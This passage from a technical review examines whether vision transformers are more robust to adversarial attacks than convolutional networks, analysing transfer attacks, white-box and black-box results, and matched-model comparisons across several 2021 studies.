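| ViT-L/16 | 94.2% | 19.6% | 85.3% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-164 | 88.0% | 34.4% | 79.9% | 44.5% |

The ResNet leads the transformers under APGD at all four values of τ the team tried, on both CIFAR datasets, although the supplement describes the transformers' robustness as "similar" to that of ResNets. At τ = 10, the ResNet leads the best transformer by 10.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 on CIFAR-100.

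Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so part of the lead at τ = 1 could reflect a different trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. That does not explain all of it, because with τ = 2 the ResNet reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 37.8% under APGD, both higher than ViT-L/16's results at τ = 10.

PGD would have made the models look much more robust. It left ViT-B/32 at 51.1% with τ = 10, nearly 22 points above its APGD score. PGD also did worse than single-step FGSM against all four models at that setting, which Carlini and colleagues treat as a sign that an iterative attack is not working properly. PGD's short steps are a likely cause.

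These results come from a single training method, which its inventors had tested on ResNets. Transformers may need different settings to benefit fully from it. The results are still evidence against a general advantage for transformers, because the ResNet did better in the only part of the study where the models differed measurably under a strong attack at this radius.

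## Transfer attacks between transformers and convolutional networks

All three March 2021 teams also ran transfer attacks, which need no access to the target's weights, between transformers and convolutional networks. Few adversarial examples made on one family worked on the other, and transformers were usually the harder targets. This was the second argument for transformers' robustness, and it needs a different interpretation from the first because a transfer result depends on both the model used to make the examples and the model attacked.

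Mahmood and colleagues define the transfer rate from a source model $i$ to a target model $j$ as

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[C_j\left(A_i(x_k)\right) \ne y_k\right],$$

where $A_i(x_k)$ is the adversarial version of image $x_k$ computed on the source, $C_j$ gives the target's label, and the bracket counts 1 when that label is wrong. The $m$ images are ones that both models classify correctly without an attack, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate.

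### Three ways of testing transfer

| Study | Attack | Largest radius on ImageNet | Score | Pairs within a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | FGSM | 0.1 (25.5 gray levels) | target's error rate | yes |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | PGD, FGSM | 1 gray level | target's accuracy | no |
| Mahmood and colleagues | best of FGSM, PGD and MIM | 0.062 (15.8 gray levels) | transfer rate | yes |

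Shao and colleagues chose FGSM because earlier work had found that single-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones. They published the results as heat maps, without exact figures. The maps show low error rates for transformers on adversarial examples made with convolutional networks, and higher error rates for convolutional networks on examples made with transformers. Attacks transferred easily between models with similar structures. The error rates probably include mistakes the models also make on unaltered images, as the team's other scores seem to. That would make a small network such as ShuffleNet (69.4% clean accuracy) look easier to fool than ViT-S/16 (77.6%) even if the attack had no effect.

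The team also used transfer attacks to check for gradient masking, and the transformers passed. This check is weak because the transformers would also have passed if the convolutional source models were too different from them for the attacks to transfer.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found only tiny effects from transfer attacks. The table gives their figures for the accuracy, in percentage points, that the target lost to a PGD attack computed on the other model in the pair.

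| Pair | ResNet's loss, ImageNet-1k | ResNet's loss, ImageNet-21k | ResNet's loss, JFT-300M | ViT's loss, ImageNet-1k | ViT's loss, ImageNet-21k | ViT's loss, JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ResNet-101x1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B/32, ResNet-50x3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ViT-L/16, ResNet-101x3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ViT-L/32, ResNet-152x4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

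With JFT-300M pretraining, the setting reported in the main text, attacks made on ViTs lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and attacks made on ResNets lowered the ViTs' accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6. The same attack methods lowered every model's accuracy by at least 55 points when run on that model's own weights. A single image accounts for a tenth of a point, so the individual figures are noisy, but the ResNet lost more than the ViT in all 12 comparisons. FGSM transferred slightly better than PGD, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.7 points instead of 1.4 for the ResNets and 0.8 instead of 0.5 for the ViTs.

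This experiment lacks a control, because the team did not try attacks from one ResNet on another or from one ViT on another. Changes of one gray level may transfer poorly between any two separately trained models, in which case the small losses have little to do with transformers.

### Transfer rates at 16 gray levels

Mahmood and colleagues did test pairs within each family, at a radius about 16 times as large. The table shows their ImageNet transfer rates for six of the seven models, with source models in rows and target models in columns.

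| Source | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-M-R50x1 | BiT-M-R152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 86.7% |
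| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | – |

The published version's caption puts the source models in the rows, but the paper's main text puts them in the columns, so readers can easily confuse the source and target models. The worked example in the text agrees with the caption.

Adversarial examples made against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 on 18.8% of images, while those made against ViT-L/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 43.7%. For BiT-M-R50x1 and ViT-L/16, the corresponding rates were 8.4% and 40.0%. Rates between the two ViTs and between the two ResNets were 87% to 91%, so the attacks could transfer.

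The BiT rows show that attacks often transfer poorly between convolutional networks, which is evidence against self-attention being the barrier. BiT-M-R50x1 and ResNet-50 are both 50-layer convolutional networks, but BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ResNet-50 on only 24.7% of images, compared with 43.7% for ViT-L/16. The two BiT models fooled each other on 24.9% and 28.0% of images. On CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ResNet-56 on 7.0% of images, compared with 13.0% for ViT-L/16.

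Image size also affects transfer. Adversarial images made against the seventh model, a ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel images, fooled the 224-pixel version 43.4% of the time and ViT-B/16 28.0% of the time. All three models are ViTs pretrained on the same dataset, but the 28.0% rate is lower than the rate at which attacks transferred from ViT-B/16 to either ResNet.

### Why the two directions differ

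Shao and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in frequency. In their account, attacks on convolutional networks exploit fine detail that is specific to the source model. Transformers respond less to such detail, so attacks on them have to use coarser patterns. Other models are more likely to be sensitive to those patterns too, so attacks generated on transformers would transfer better.

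The asymmetry could equally arise because transformers are harder targets, and the figures from Mahmood and colleagues tend to support this. Their BiT models allow ResNets and ViTs to be compared against the same networks, both as sources and as targets. Attacks generated on the two ResNets fooled BiT-M-R50x1 more often than attacks generated on the two ViTs (54% to 55% of images, compared with 40% to 41%), but there was little difference against BiT-M-R152x4. Attacks generated on the BiT models fooled the ResNets on 12.0% to 24.7% of images and the ViTs on 7.6% to 9.8%. The comparison is only suggestive because BiT models are themselves convolutional, which may make ResNets both better sources and easier targets.

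ResNets may also be easier to disturb with any change of this size, adversarial or not. Mahmood and colleagues plotted how each model's label changes as noise grows, using only one image per dataset. The ResNets were very sensitive even to random noise, while the ViTs mostly were not. The transfer rates suggest this effect is limited. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full radius, whichever model supplies the gradient, yet FGSM examples from BiT-M-R152x4 fooled ResNet-50 on 13.2% of images, compared with 42.4% for those from ViT-L/16. The size of the change alone therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the higher rate.

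Neither explanation fits the CIFAR-100 results, where the asymmetry between ViTs and ordinary ResNets is reversed. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-56 fooled ViT-B/16 on 22.2% of images, while those made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-56 on 9.0%. The ResNet was the better source in all eight pairings of a ResNet with a model that uses self-attention. On CIFAR-10, the ViTs were the better sources, as they were on ImageNet, so the asymmetry is not a fixed property of the two architectures.

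### Weak attacks and dissimilar models

A target can survive a transfer attack without being robust. For a small FGSM step, write $g_s$ and $g_t$ for the gradients of the source's and the target's loss at the same image. The target's loss then rises by about

$$\varepsilon\, g_t^\top \text{sign}(g_s) = \varepsilon\, \|g_t\|_1\,(2p-1),$$

where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the target's gradient and $p$ is the share of that sum on pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. In a white-box attack, $p$ is 1. If $p$ is 0.55, the transfer attack raises the loss only a tenth as much as a direct attack would.

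A robust target has a small $\|g_t\|_1$, which also protects it from direct attacks. A $p$ near one half means only that the models are dissimilar. In all three studies, direct attacks broke the transformers at radii no larger than those used in the transfer tests, so the low transfer rates mostly reflect dissimilarity. Under the formula, transfer rates can also differ between the two directions, because both $\|g_t\|_1$ and the weighting in $p$ depend on which model is the target.

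The choice of attack changes the rate just as much. These are the separate ImageNet results behind some of the maximum rates that Mahmood and colleagues report:

| Source and target | FGSM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ViT-L/16 | 17.7% | 5.8% | 18.8% |
| ViT-L/16 to ResNet-50 | 42.4% | 19.6% | 43.7% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 to ViT-L/16 | 8.4% | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 86.7% |

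PGD succeeded on every image in the white-box tests at this radius, but its examples made with ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 less than a third as often as MIM's did. Testing only PGD would have made transfer between the two families look much weaker. The team ran the multi-step transfer attacks for ten steps, half as many as PGD took in the white-box tests. If they kept the same step size, PGD and MIM could reach only half the permitted radius, and the rates in the table are too low.

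*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings and found that some earlier papers had made unfair comparisons. With ResNet-50 as the source and a perturbation radius of 16 gray levels, the success rate against a ViT was 7.5% for a basic multi-step attack, 11.9% for FGSM, 14.5% for MIM and 46.3% for GRA, a newer gradient-based attack. The ViT was the same in every test, so the sixfold range in success rates came entirely from the attacks.

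The results also include an adversarially trained model. The basic multi-step attack had a 39.7% success rate against it, more than five times the rate against the undefended ViT. This doesn't show that the undefended ViT is more robust. The adversarially trained model's rate barely changed between the basic attack, FGSM and MIM, so most of the "successes" are probably images it misclassifies even without an attack.

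Shared training can matter more to transfer than shared architecture. In one CIFAR-10 test, Mahmood and colleagues let the attacker train a substitute model on a tenth of the target's training data and compute the attack on the substitute. With a convolutional VGG-16 as the substitute, ViT-L/16 kept 84.4% robust accuracy, BiT-M-R101x3 kept 66.1% and ResNet-56 kept 22.6%. A ViT-B/32 trained from scratch was an even worse substitute for attacking ViT-L/16, which kept 92.4%. Pretraining the ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-21k, as the target had been, cut the target's robust accuracy to 53.0%. A transformer trained from scratch on so few images is a poor classifier, which may explain much of the difference, but sharing the target's architecture was clearly not enough to make the attack transfer well.

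### An ensemble of a ViT and a BiT model

When attacks transfer poorly between two models, choosing between the models at random may work as a defense. Mahmood and colleagues combined ViT-L/16 with a large BiT model and picked one at random to classify each input. If an attack fools the ViT with probability $s_V$ and the BiT model with probability $s_B$, its expected success rate is $(s_V+s_B)/2$. On ImageNet, MIM examples computed on the 512-pixel ViT fooled that model every time and fooled BiT-M-R152x4 on 26.3% of images. The expected success rate is therefore 63.15%, so the ensemble would have 36.85% robust accuracy against this attack, compared with 0% for the ViT alone.

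The ensemble held up well against attackers without access to the weights. Under RayS, which sees only output labels, its robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Against an attacker who trained a substitute model on all the CIFAR-10 training data, its robust accuracy was 57%, a gain of 26.2 points. Its clean accuracy stayed near that of the individual models.

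Low transfer may not fully explain the RayS result. RayS adjusts its search after each output, and a defense that switches models at random can return different outputs for the same query. Testing the same defense with two models between which attacks transfer easily would show how much of the gain comes from the switching.

The defense failed against an attacker with both sets of weights. Mahmood and colleagues built a white-box attack that uses the gradients of both models at once, and report success rates of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. Their supplement lists 12.7% robust accuracy for ImageNet, which would make the last figure 87.3%. Either way, most images have a single small change that fools both architectures. Attacks computed on one model seldom find it because they don't optimize against the other model.

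### Stronger transfer attacks since 2021

Follow-up work in June 2021 examined whether adversarial examples from ViTs transferred weakly because of the models' features or because of the attacks. It found that existing attacks transferred better when they used class information from every block of the source ViT instead of only its final output, so at least part of the weakness was due to the attacks.

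Later methods made attacks transfer much better from transformers to convolutional networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports an average success rate of 84.3% from ViT-B against six convolutional networks, 33.4 points above plain MIM. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), every method tested had a much lower success rate from Inception-v3, a convolutional network, to ViT-B/16 than in the opposite direction. Transformers were also better sources than convolutional networks for attacks on MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, two models built from plain feed-forward layers. That fits the idea that transformers produce more transferable examples, although both targets also split images into patches, which may make them more like a ViT.

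*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. The attack alters an image through its compressed representation in an image-generation model, which favors smooth, coarse changes over pixel-level noise. The table compares the attack with the best of seven rivals and gives its average success rate against four transformers and against the four convolutional targets other than the source.

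| Source | Best rival on ViT-B/16 | New attack on ViT-B/16 | New attack, four transformers | New attack, four convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 71.3% | 86.5% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 66.6% | 81.7% | 91.7% | 91.2% |
| VGG-16 | 38.8% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 99.3% |

Shaar and colleagues use a nominal radius of 16 gray levels, almost the same as in the 2021 ImageNet tests by Mahmood and colleagues, where attacks built on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 23.8% of images. But Shaar and colleagues penalize changes beyond that radius rather than forbid them, so larger changes may account for some of their attack's lead over attacks with a strict limit.

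That objection applies less to the last two columns, because every target in a row received the same images. With ResNet-152 as the source, transformers were no harder to fool on average than convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 was still the most resistant target in each row, and with VGG-16 as the source, its advantage over the most resistant convolutional network was 4.7 points. The other three transformers (PiT, Visformer and Swin) borrow design features from convolutional networks.

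## Later 2021 studies that reported the same advantage

Three more comparisons appeared between May and October 2021, and all three favored transformers. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared ViT with BiT. Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked several ViTs and three convolutional networks. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) added MLP-Mixer. In October, Benz and colleagues summarized the shared finding of the concurrent work as "vision transformers are more robust than CNNs".

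| Study | Transformers | Convolutional networks | White-box attacks | Radius in gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Chen | ViT, 87M to 307M parameters, ImageNet-21k | BiT-M, 26M to 937M, ImageNet-21k | PGD on 100 images, loss only | 0.26 |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | ViT, 49M to 304M, listed as ImageNet-21k | ResNet50, ResNeXt50 and VGG16, ImageNet-1k | FGSM, 10-step PGD, AutoAttack | 1, 2 and 4 |
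| Benz and colleagues | ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-1k | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with and without 940M extra images | FGSM, 20-step PGD, C&W, DeepFool | 0.1 to 3 |

### Corrupted and unusual images

Most of Paul and Chen's evidence comes from tests without adversarial attacks. They used six ImageNet test sets, covering corruptions, small common perturbations, artistic renditions of the classes, photographs that models tend to misclassify, objects from unknown classes, and swapped backgrounds.

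Their main comparison is fairer than most. ViT-L/16 has 305M parameters and 85.2% ImageNet accuracy, and the BiT-M ResNet-101x3 has 388M and 84.7%. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, although the ViT's training used a different optimizer and added dropout. On ImageNet-C, the ViT had a mean corruption error of 45.5 and the BiT model 58.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100.

Paul and Chen's best-known result is that ViT-L/16 reached 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times the score of ResNet-101x3. But figures in their appendix imply that ResNet-101x3 scored about 10.4%, which makes the ratio 2.7. The published ratio fits the much smaller ResNet-101x1, which scored about 6.4%.

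The ViT's lead also varied widely with the type of corruption. At the highest severity it led ResNet-101x3 by 20 points on glass blur and 21 on fog, but by only 3 on Gaussian noise (39.1% against 36.3%). ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as the BiT-M ResNet-50x1 but scored lower on Gaussian noise, 23.3% to 26.3%. Gaussian noise changes every pixel by a small amount, which makes it one of the corruptions most similar to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but it is random, so it does not test the worst case.

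Paul and Chen also added wave patterns of many frequencies to 1,000 images and measured the error rate for each pattern. The median error rate was 40.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT, a larger convolutional network with better pretraining, and 7.6% for the ViT. Switching from the ResNet-50 to BiT thus removed almost three quarters of the difference between the ResNet-50 and the ViT, which shows that much of an apparent architectural advantage can come from other differences between models.

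### Loss curves from a weak attack

Paul and Chen made only one comparison under PGD, using 100 images that ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 both classified correctly. They set the radius to 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.001 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 and the smallest radius that Shao and colleagues tried. The ViT's loss rose more slowly with the number of attack steps, so Paul and Chen concluded that its loss surface is smoother.

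They did not report how many of the 100 images changed class. The slower rise may only reflect smaller scores, as with the convergence plots of Shao and colleagues. The result is compatible with a transformer advantage at a quarter of a gray level, but it includes no robust accuracy figures to compare.

Paul and Chen also ran DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the class boundaries as flat and steps toward the nearest one. They studied the frequencies in the resulting perturbations but did not compare their sizes. The perturbations that fooled the convolutional networks were concentrated in low frequencies, which fits poorly with the view that attacks on such networks exploit fine detail.

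### Little or no gap at one gray level and above

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested much larger changes. They chose 1,000 images that every target model classified correctly, so all the models started at 100% accuracy. The table gives the success rate of 10-step PGD with changes of one gray level.

| Model | Type | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 72.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 78.4% |
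| ResNet50 | convolutional | 79.1% |
| ResNeXt50 | convolutional | 79.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 98.0% |

The two modern convolutional networks fall between the transformers. ViT-S/16 does better than ResNet50 by 7 points and ViT-B/16 does worse by 6, and both differences are more than three times their standard error. The three transformers average 78.5% and the three convolutional networks 85.6%. Without VGG16, the convolutional average is 79.4%, so that one older network accounts for nearly all of the difference between the families.

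The attack was probably weak as well. ResNeXt50 still classified about 20% of the images correctly under it. When Shao and colleagues ran 40-step PGD at a smaller radius, 0.77 gray levels, what was very probably the same architecture classified only 3.2% correctly. Testing only images that every model gets right without an attack raises the scores, but is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If such images make up at least half of an ordinary sample, at most 6.4% of them could have stayed correctly classified under Shao and colleagues' attack. The rest of the difference must come from a less effective attack or different weights. A better attack could easily change a ranking with gaps of 6 or 7 points.

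At four gray levels, PGD succeeded on between 98.4% and 100% of images for every model, so no useful gap remained.

AutoAttack would be a better guide, but Aldahdooh and colleagues published only its average success rate over the three radii, on a chart whose axis runs from 88% to 100%. The average still limits what could have happened at each radius. Write $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_4$ for the success rates at one, two and four gray levels, and $A$ for their average. Since no rate can exceed 100%,

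$$a_1 = 3A - a_2 - a_4 \ge 3A - 200\%.$$

An average of 88% is compatible with a success rate as low as 64% at a radius of one gray level. A larger radius cannot make a sound attack less successful, so the success rate at four gray levels, $a_4$, must be at least as high as the average. Judging by the PGD results, it is higher still, because AutoAttack is normally stronger than ten steps of PGD. The models can hardly differ by more than a percentage point or two at four gray levels.

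Averaging also hides which perturbation size produced a difference. If two models differ by 9 points at one gray level and tie at two and four, their averages differ by 3 points.

### Transformers without extra training data

Benz and colleagues provide the most useful white-box results of the three studies because they tested radii at which the models still differ. They used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with the same classes as ImageNet. The table gives the error rate after 20-step PGD at four radii, measured in gray levels. The last two columns give the average $\ell_2$ length of the change that C&W and DeepFool needed.

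| Model | Error without attack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 9.3% | 22.6% | 63.6% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 0.468 | 0.425 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k | 10.7% | 22.8% | 60.1% | 95.8% | 100% | 0.459 | 0.548 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | 14.4% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 96.8% | 99.5% | 0.408 | 0.308 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1k | 20.8% | 44.9% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 0.335 | 0.261 |
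| Mixer-L/16 | 20.0% | 41.1% | 67.3% | 92.1% | 99.4% | 0.297 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-50, 940M extra images | 3.7% | 39.4% | 90.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 0.380 | 0.149 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.371 | 0.287 |

The ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k and the plain ResNet-50 had the same training images and almost the same accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set (76.7% and 76.1%). Under PGD, the ViT's error rate was 18 points lower at 0.3 gray levels, 10.8 points lower at 0.5, 2.7 points lower at 1 and 0.5 points lower at 3. Pretraining data therefore cannot explain the gap at small radii, but the ViT is more than three times as large and the training recipes may differ.

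PGD had the same effect on this ViT at a radius of 0.5 as it had on the ResNet at 0.3, and it took a radius of about 1 to match its effect on the ResNet at 0.5. The ViT therefore withstood perturbations roughly twice as large, an advantage near the lower end of what Shao and colleagues found. In a separate test on the full validation set at 0.3 gray levels, the ViT and Mixer models were each more robust than either ResNet on over 945 of the 1,000 classes.

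Benz and colleagues note that Mixer-L/16 has a higher error rate than ResNet-50 at the smallest radius, an apparent reversal that arises because their error rates include images the models misclassify without an attack. Mixer-L/16 has nearly three times as many such images as ResNet-50. Of the images each model classified correctly before the attack, PGD fooled Mixer-L/16 on about 26% and ResNet-50 on 31%.

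The $\ell_2$ results are less favorable to transformers. With ImageNet-1k training, fooling ViT-L/16 took a smaller change than fooling ResNet-50 under both C&W and DeepFool. Fooling ViT-B/16 with the same training data took a larger change than fooling ResNet-50, by 10% under C&W and 7% under DeepFool. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, these margins were 26% and 48%. A model's initial mistakes may again distort the comparison, since an image that is already misclassified needs no change. If the averages include zeros for such images, correcting for them would put ViT-L/16 slightly ahead of ResNet-50 under C&W, at 0.42 against 0.40.

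Benz and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. The rounding errors that Jain and Dutta found in attention layers can weaken both PGD and C&W, so these results may overstate the transformers' robustness.

### Black-box attacks and universal perturbations

Benz and colleagues tested two attacks that only query the model, on 100 images each. The Boundary Attack uses only the output label. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it toward the original while keeping the label wrong. The final images differed from the originals by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74 for ResNet-50, 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 7.41 for ViT-L/16, with both ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

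Taken literally, that makes ViT-L/16 more than four times as robust as ResNet-50. C&W found changes of 0.459 and 0.371 for the same two models, a ratio of 1.2. The Boundary Attack's changes were about 16 times larger than C&W's for the ViT and 5 times larger for the ResNet, so its results mostly measure how inefficiently it searches. That inefficiency could matter to an attacker with few queries, but the results are poor evidence of how close the nearest adversarial example is.

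The second attack, Bandits, estimates gradients from the model's responses. It succeeded on 91% of images for ViT-B/16 and 94% for ResNet-50, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 100 images. However, it needed an average of 1,307 queries for ViT-B/16 and 743 for ResNet-50. ViT-L/16 was harder to attack, with a success rate of 81% and an average of 2,558 queries.

Transfer attacks at 16 gray levels showed the same asymmetry that the March studies had reported. ResNet-50 misclassified 31.7% of the adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16, while ViT-B/16 misclassified 17.7% of those made on ResNet-50. ViT-L/16 misclassified 13.6% of the ResNet-50 examples, only 3 points above its error rate on clean images.

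A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every image. With a radius of 10 gray levels and access to the weights, it gave these error rates:

| Model | Perturbation made on the model itself | Perturbation made on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 13.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.8% | 11.6% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 63.3% |

ViT-B/16 did no better than ResNet-50 in the white-box test. The transformers had an advantage when the perturbation came from another model. The ResNet-18 column favors the transformers because it pairs ResNet-50 with a closely related model, but a perturbation made on ViT-B/16 still raised ResNet-50's error rate to 37.2%.

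The Mixer results are strange because universal perturbations caused more errors than larger perturbations tailored to each image. A universal perturbation from any of the models gave both Mixers an error rate above 95%. Tailored transfer attacks with a radius of 16 gray levels gave them between 24% and 51% when the source was a ViT or a ResNet. Benz and colleagues offer no clear explanation. The Mixers may have a real weakness to repeated patterns, or the test may have been flawed. Random noise of the same size as the universal perturbations would have been a useful control.

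### The stripe experiment

To explain why convolutional networks are easier to fool, Benz and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a ViT, each with just under 5M parameters, to tell two images apart. Each image had a black stripe through the center of a gray background, vertical in one and horizontal in the other. The C&W attack needed an $\ell_2$ change of 12.6 to fool the convolutional network, 25.1 for the fully connected one and 27.8 for the ViT.

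The attack drew one faint stripe in the center of the image, in the direction of the other class, when it targeted the fully connected network, but it drew stripes across the whole image when it targeted the convolutional network. Benz and colleagues attribute this to shift invariance, the tendency of a convolutional network to recognize a pattern wherever it occurs, which would let an attacker add a little evidence for the other class at every position.

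A linear example shows why this could reduce robustness. Take an image of $n$ pixels in which one pixel is one unit brighter than the gray background for the first class and one unit darker for the second. A classifier that looks only at that pixel makes a mistake once the change has an $\ell_2$ length of 1. A fully shift-invariant linear classifier has to give all pixels the same weight, so it can only add up their brightness. Lowering every pixel by $1/n$ cancels the bright pixel, and the length of that change is

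$$\sqrt{n \cdot \frac{1}{n^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or 1/224 for a grayscale image of 224×224 pixels.

The experiment illustrates this mechanism but is weak evidence that it explains the results on ImageNet. It used only two images, and the attack changed the same two that the networks had trained on. The changes were also over 30 times larger than those that fooled ResNet-50 on real photographs. A better test would compare convolutional networks that differ only in how shift-invariant they are. Benz, Zhang and colleagues became more cautious about the explanation over time. *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, a shorter version they presented at a workshop earlier in 2021, attributed the lower robustness of convolutional networks to shift invariance in its abstract. In October they wrote "partially attributed" and called the link vague.

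### How independent the confirmations were

The workshop paper and the October paper count as one study because their white-box scores are identical for the models they share. The main addition in October was two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k.

Benz and colleagues' work is the best independent check on the PGD results of Shao and colleagues, because it used different images and attack settings. Interpolating between the radii that Benz and colleagues tested gives a robust accuracy at radius 0.001 of about 46% for the pretrained ViT-B/16 and 25% for ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues reported 48.9% for ViT-B/16 and 28.2% for their ResNet. The close match also suggests that the suspected normalization mistake did not lower Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 score much.

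However, several of the models were probably the same. Both teams tested a ResNet-50 with 940 million extra pretraining images and a clean accuracy of 81.2%, almost certainly from the same checkpoint. Its error rate at 0.3 gray levels was 3.9 points higher than the plain ResNet-50's. This agrees with Shao and colleagues that such pretraining does not help, but it adds little independent support if both teams tested the same weights.

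The study by Aldahdooh and colleagues overlaps more with the first one. Their ViT-S/16 has 49M parameters, the same size as timm's own design, which Shao and colleagues had also used. Their comparison also includes a ResNeXt50 and VGG16 again. If they used the same checkpoint, its ImageNet-21k label is very probably wrong here too. ViT-S/16 was also the only transformer in their PGD test that clearly beat the two modern convolutional networks at a perturbation of one gray level.

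Paul and Chen compared ViT with BiT, a different pairing that Mahmood and colleagues had already attacked at a large radius. The team overlapped with that of Shao and colleagues, as Pin-Yu Chen co-wrote both papers. Comparing ViT with BiT could have tested the claim about architecture with pretraining data held equal, but 100 loss curves at a quarter of a gray level were too few for that. The October paper came closer with a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 both trained on ImageNet-1k, but these models differ in size, one of the mismatches that Bai and colleagues set out to remove.

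## Bai and colleagues: a transformer and a ResNet of equal size and accuracy

In November 2021, eight months after the first studies, Bai, Mei and colleagues retested the claim in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, using a transformer and a convolutional network of nearly equal size and accuracy. They concluded that transformers are no more robust to adversarial attacks. Their evidence is good for adversarially trained models but weaker for undefended ones.

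### The case against the earlier comparisons

Bai and colleagues argued that the March studies by Shao and colleagues and by Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared models of unequal size, such as a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a ViT-B with 86 million. The models also differed in training data, augmentation and number of epochs (passes through the training images), and neither team did much to measure the effect of those differences.

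Both criticisms fit the first version of Shao and colleagues' paper, which did not yet include DeiT. The transformer closest in size to its 25M-parameter ResNet was T2T-ViT-14, with 22M parameters. The two were almost equally robust to AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001. The criticism about size fits Bhojanapalli and colleagues' paper less well, because the ResNet was the larger model in three of the four pairs for which they gave exact scores.

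### How closely the new pair matched

| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25M | 22M |
| Training images | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90 | 0.0005, lowered along a cosine curve |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAug, MixUp, CutMix |
| Clean accuracy | 76.9% | 76.8% |

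AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, while SGD uses one learning rate for all of them. The three augmentations are part of DeiT's usual training recipe. RandAug distorts images, MixUp blends them, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one into another.

Bai and colleagues shortened the transformer's training to make the accuracies equal. DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs, with further measures such as erasing random rectangles in the images and skipping random layers. With the full training, their DeiT-S reached 79.9% accuracy, 3.1 points higher than with the short version. The ResNet-50 gained only 1.2 points from the same 300-epoch setup.

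Equal clean accuracy is useful because neither model has a lead before the attack. But the undefended models still differed in optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation. *In Transformer We Trust?* therefore overstates how closely they were matched when it says the study equalized both capacity and training settings.

### The undefended models under AutoAttack

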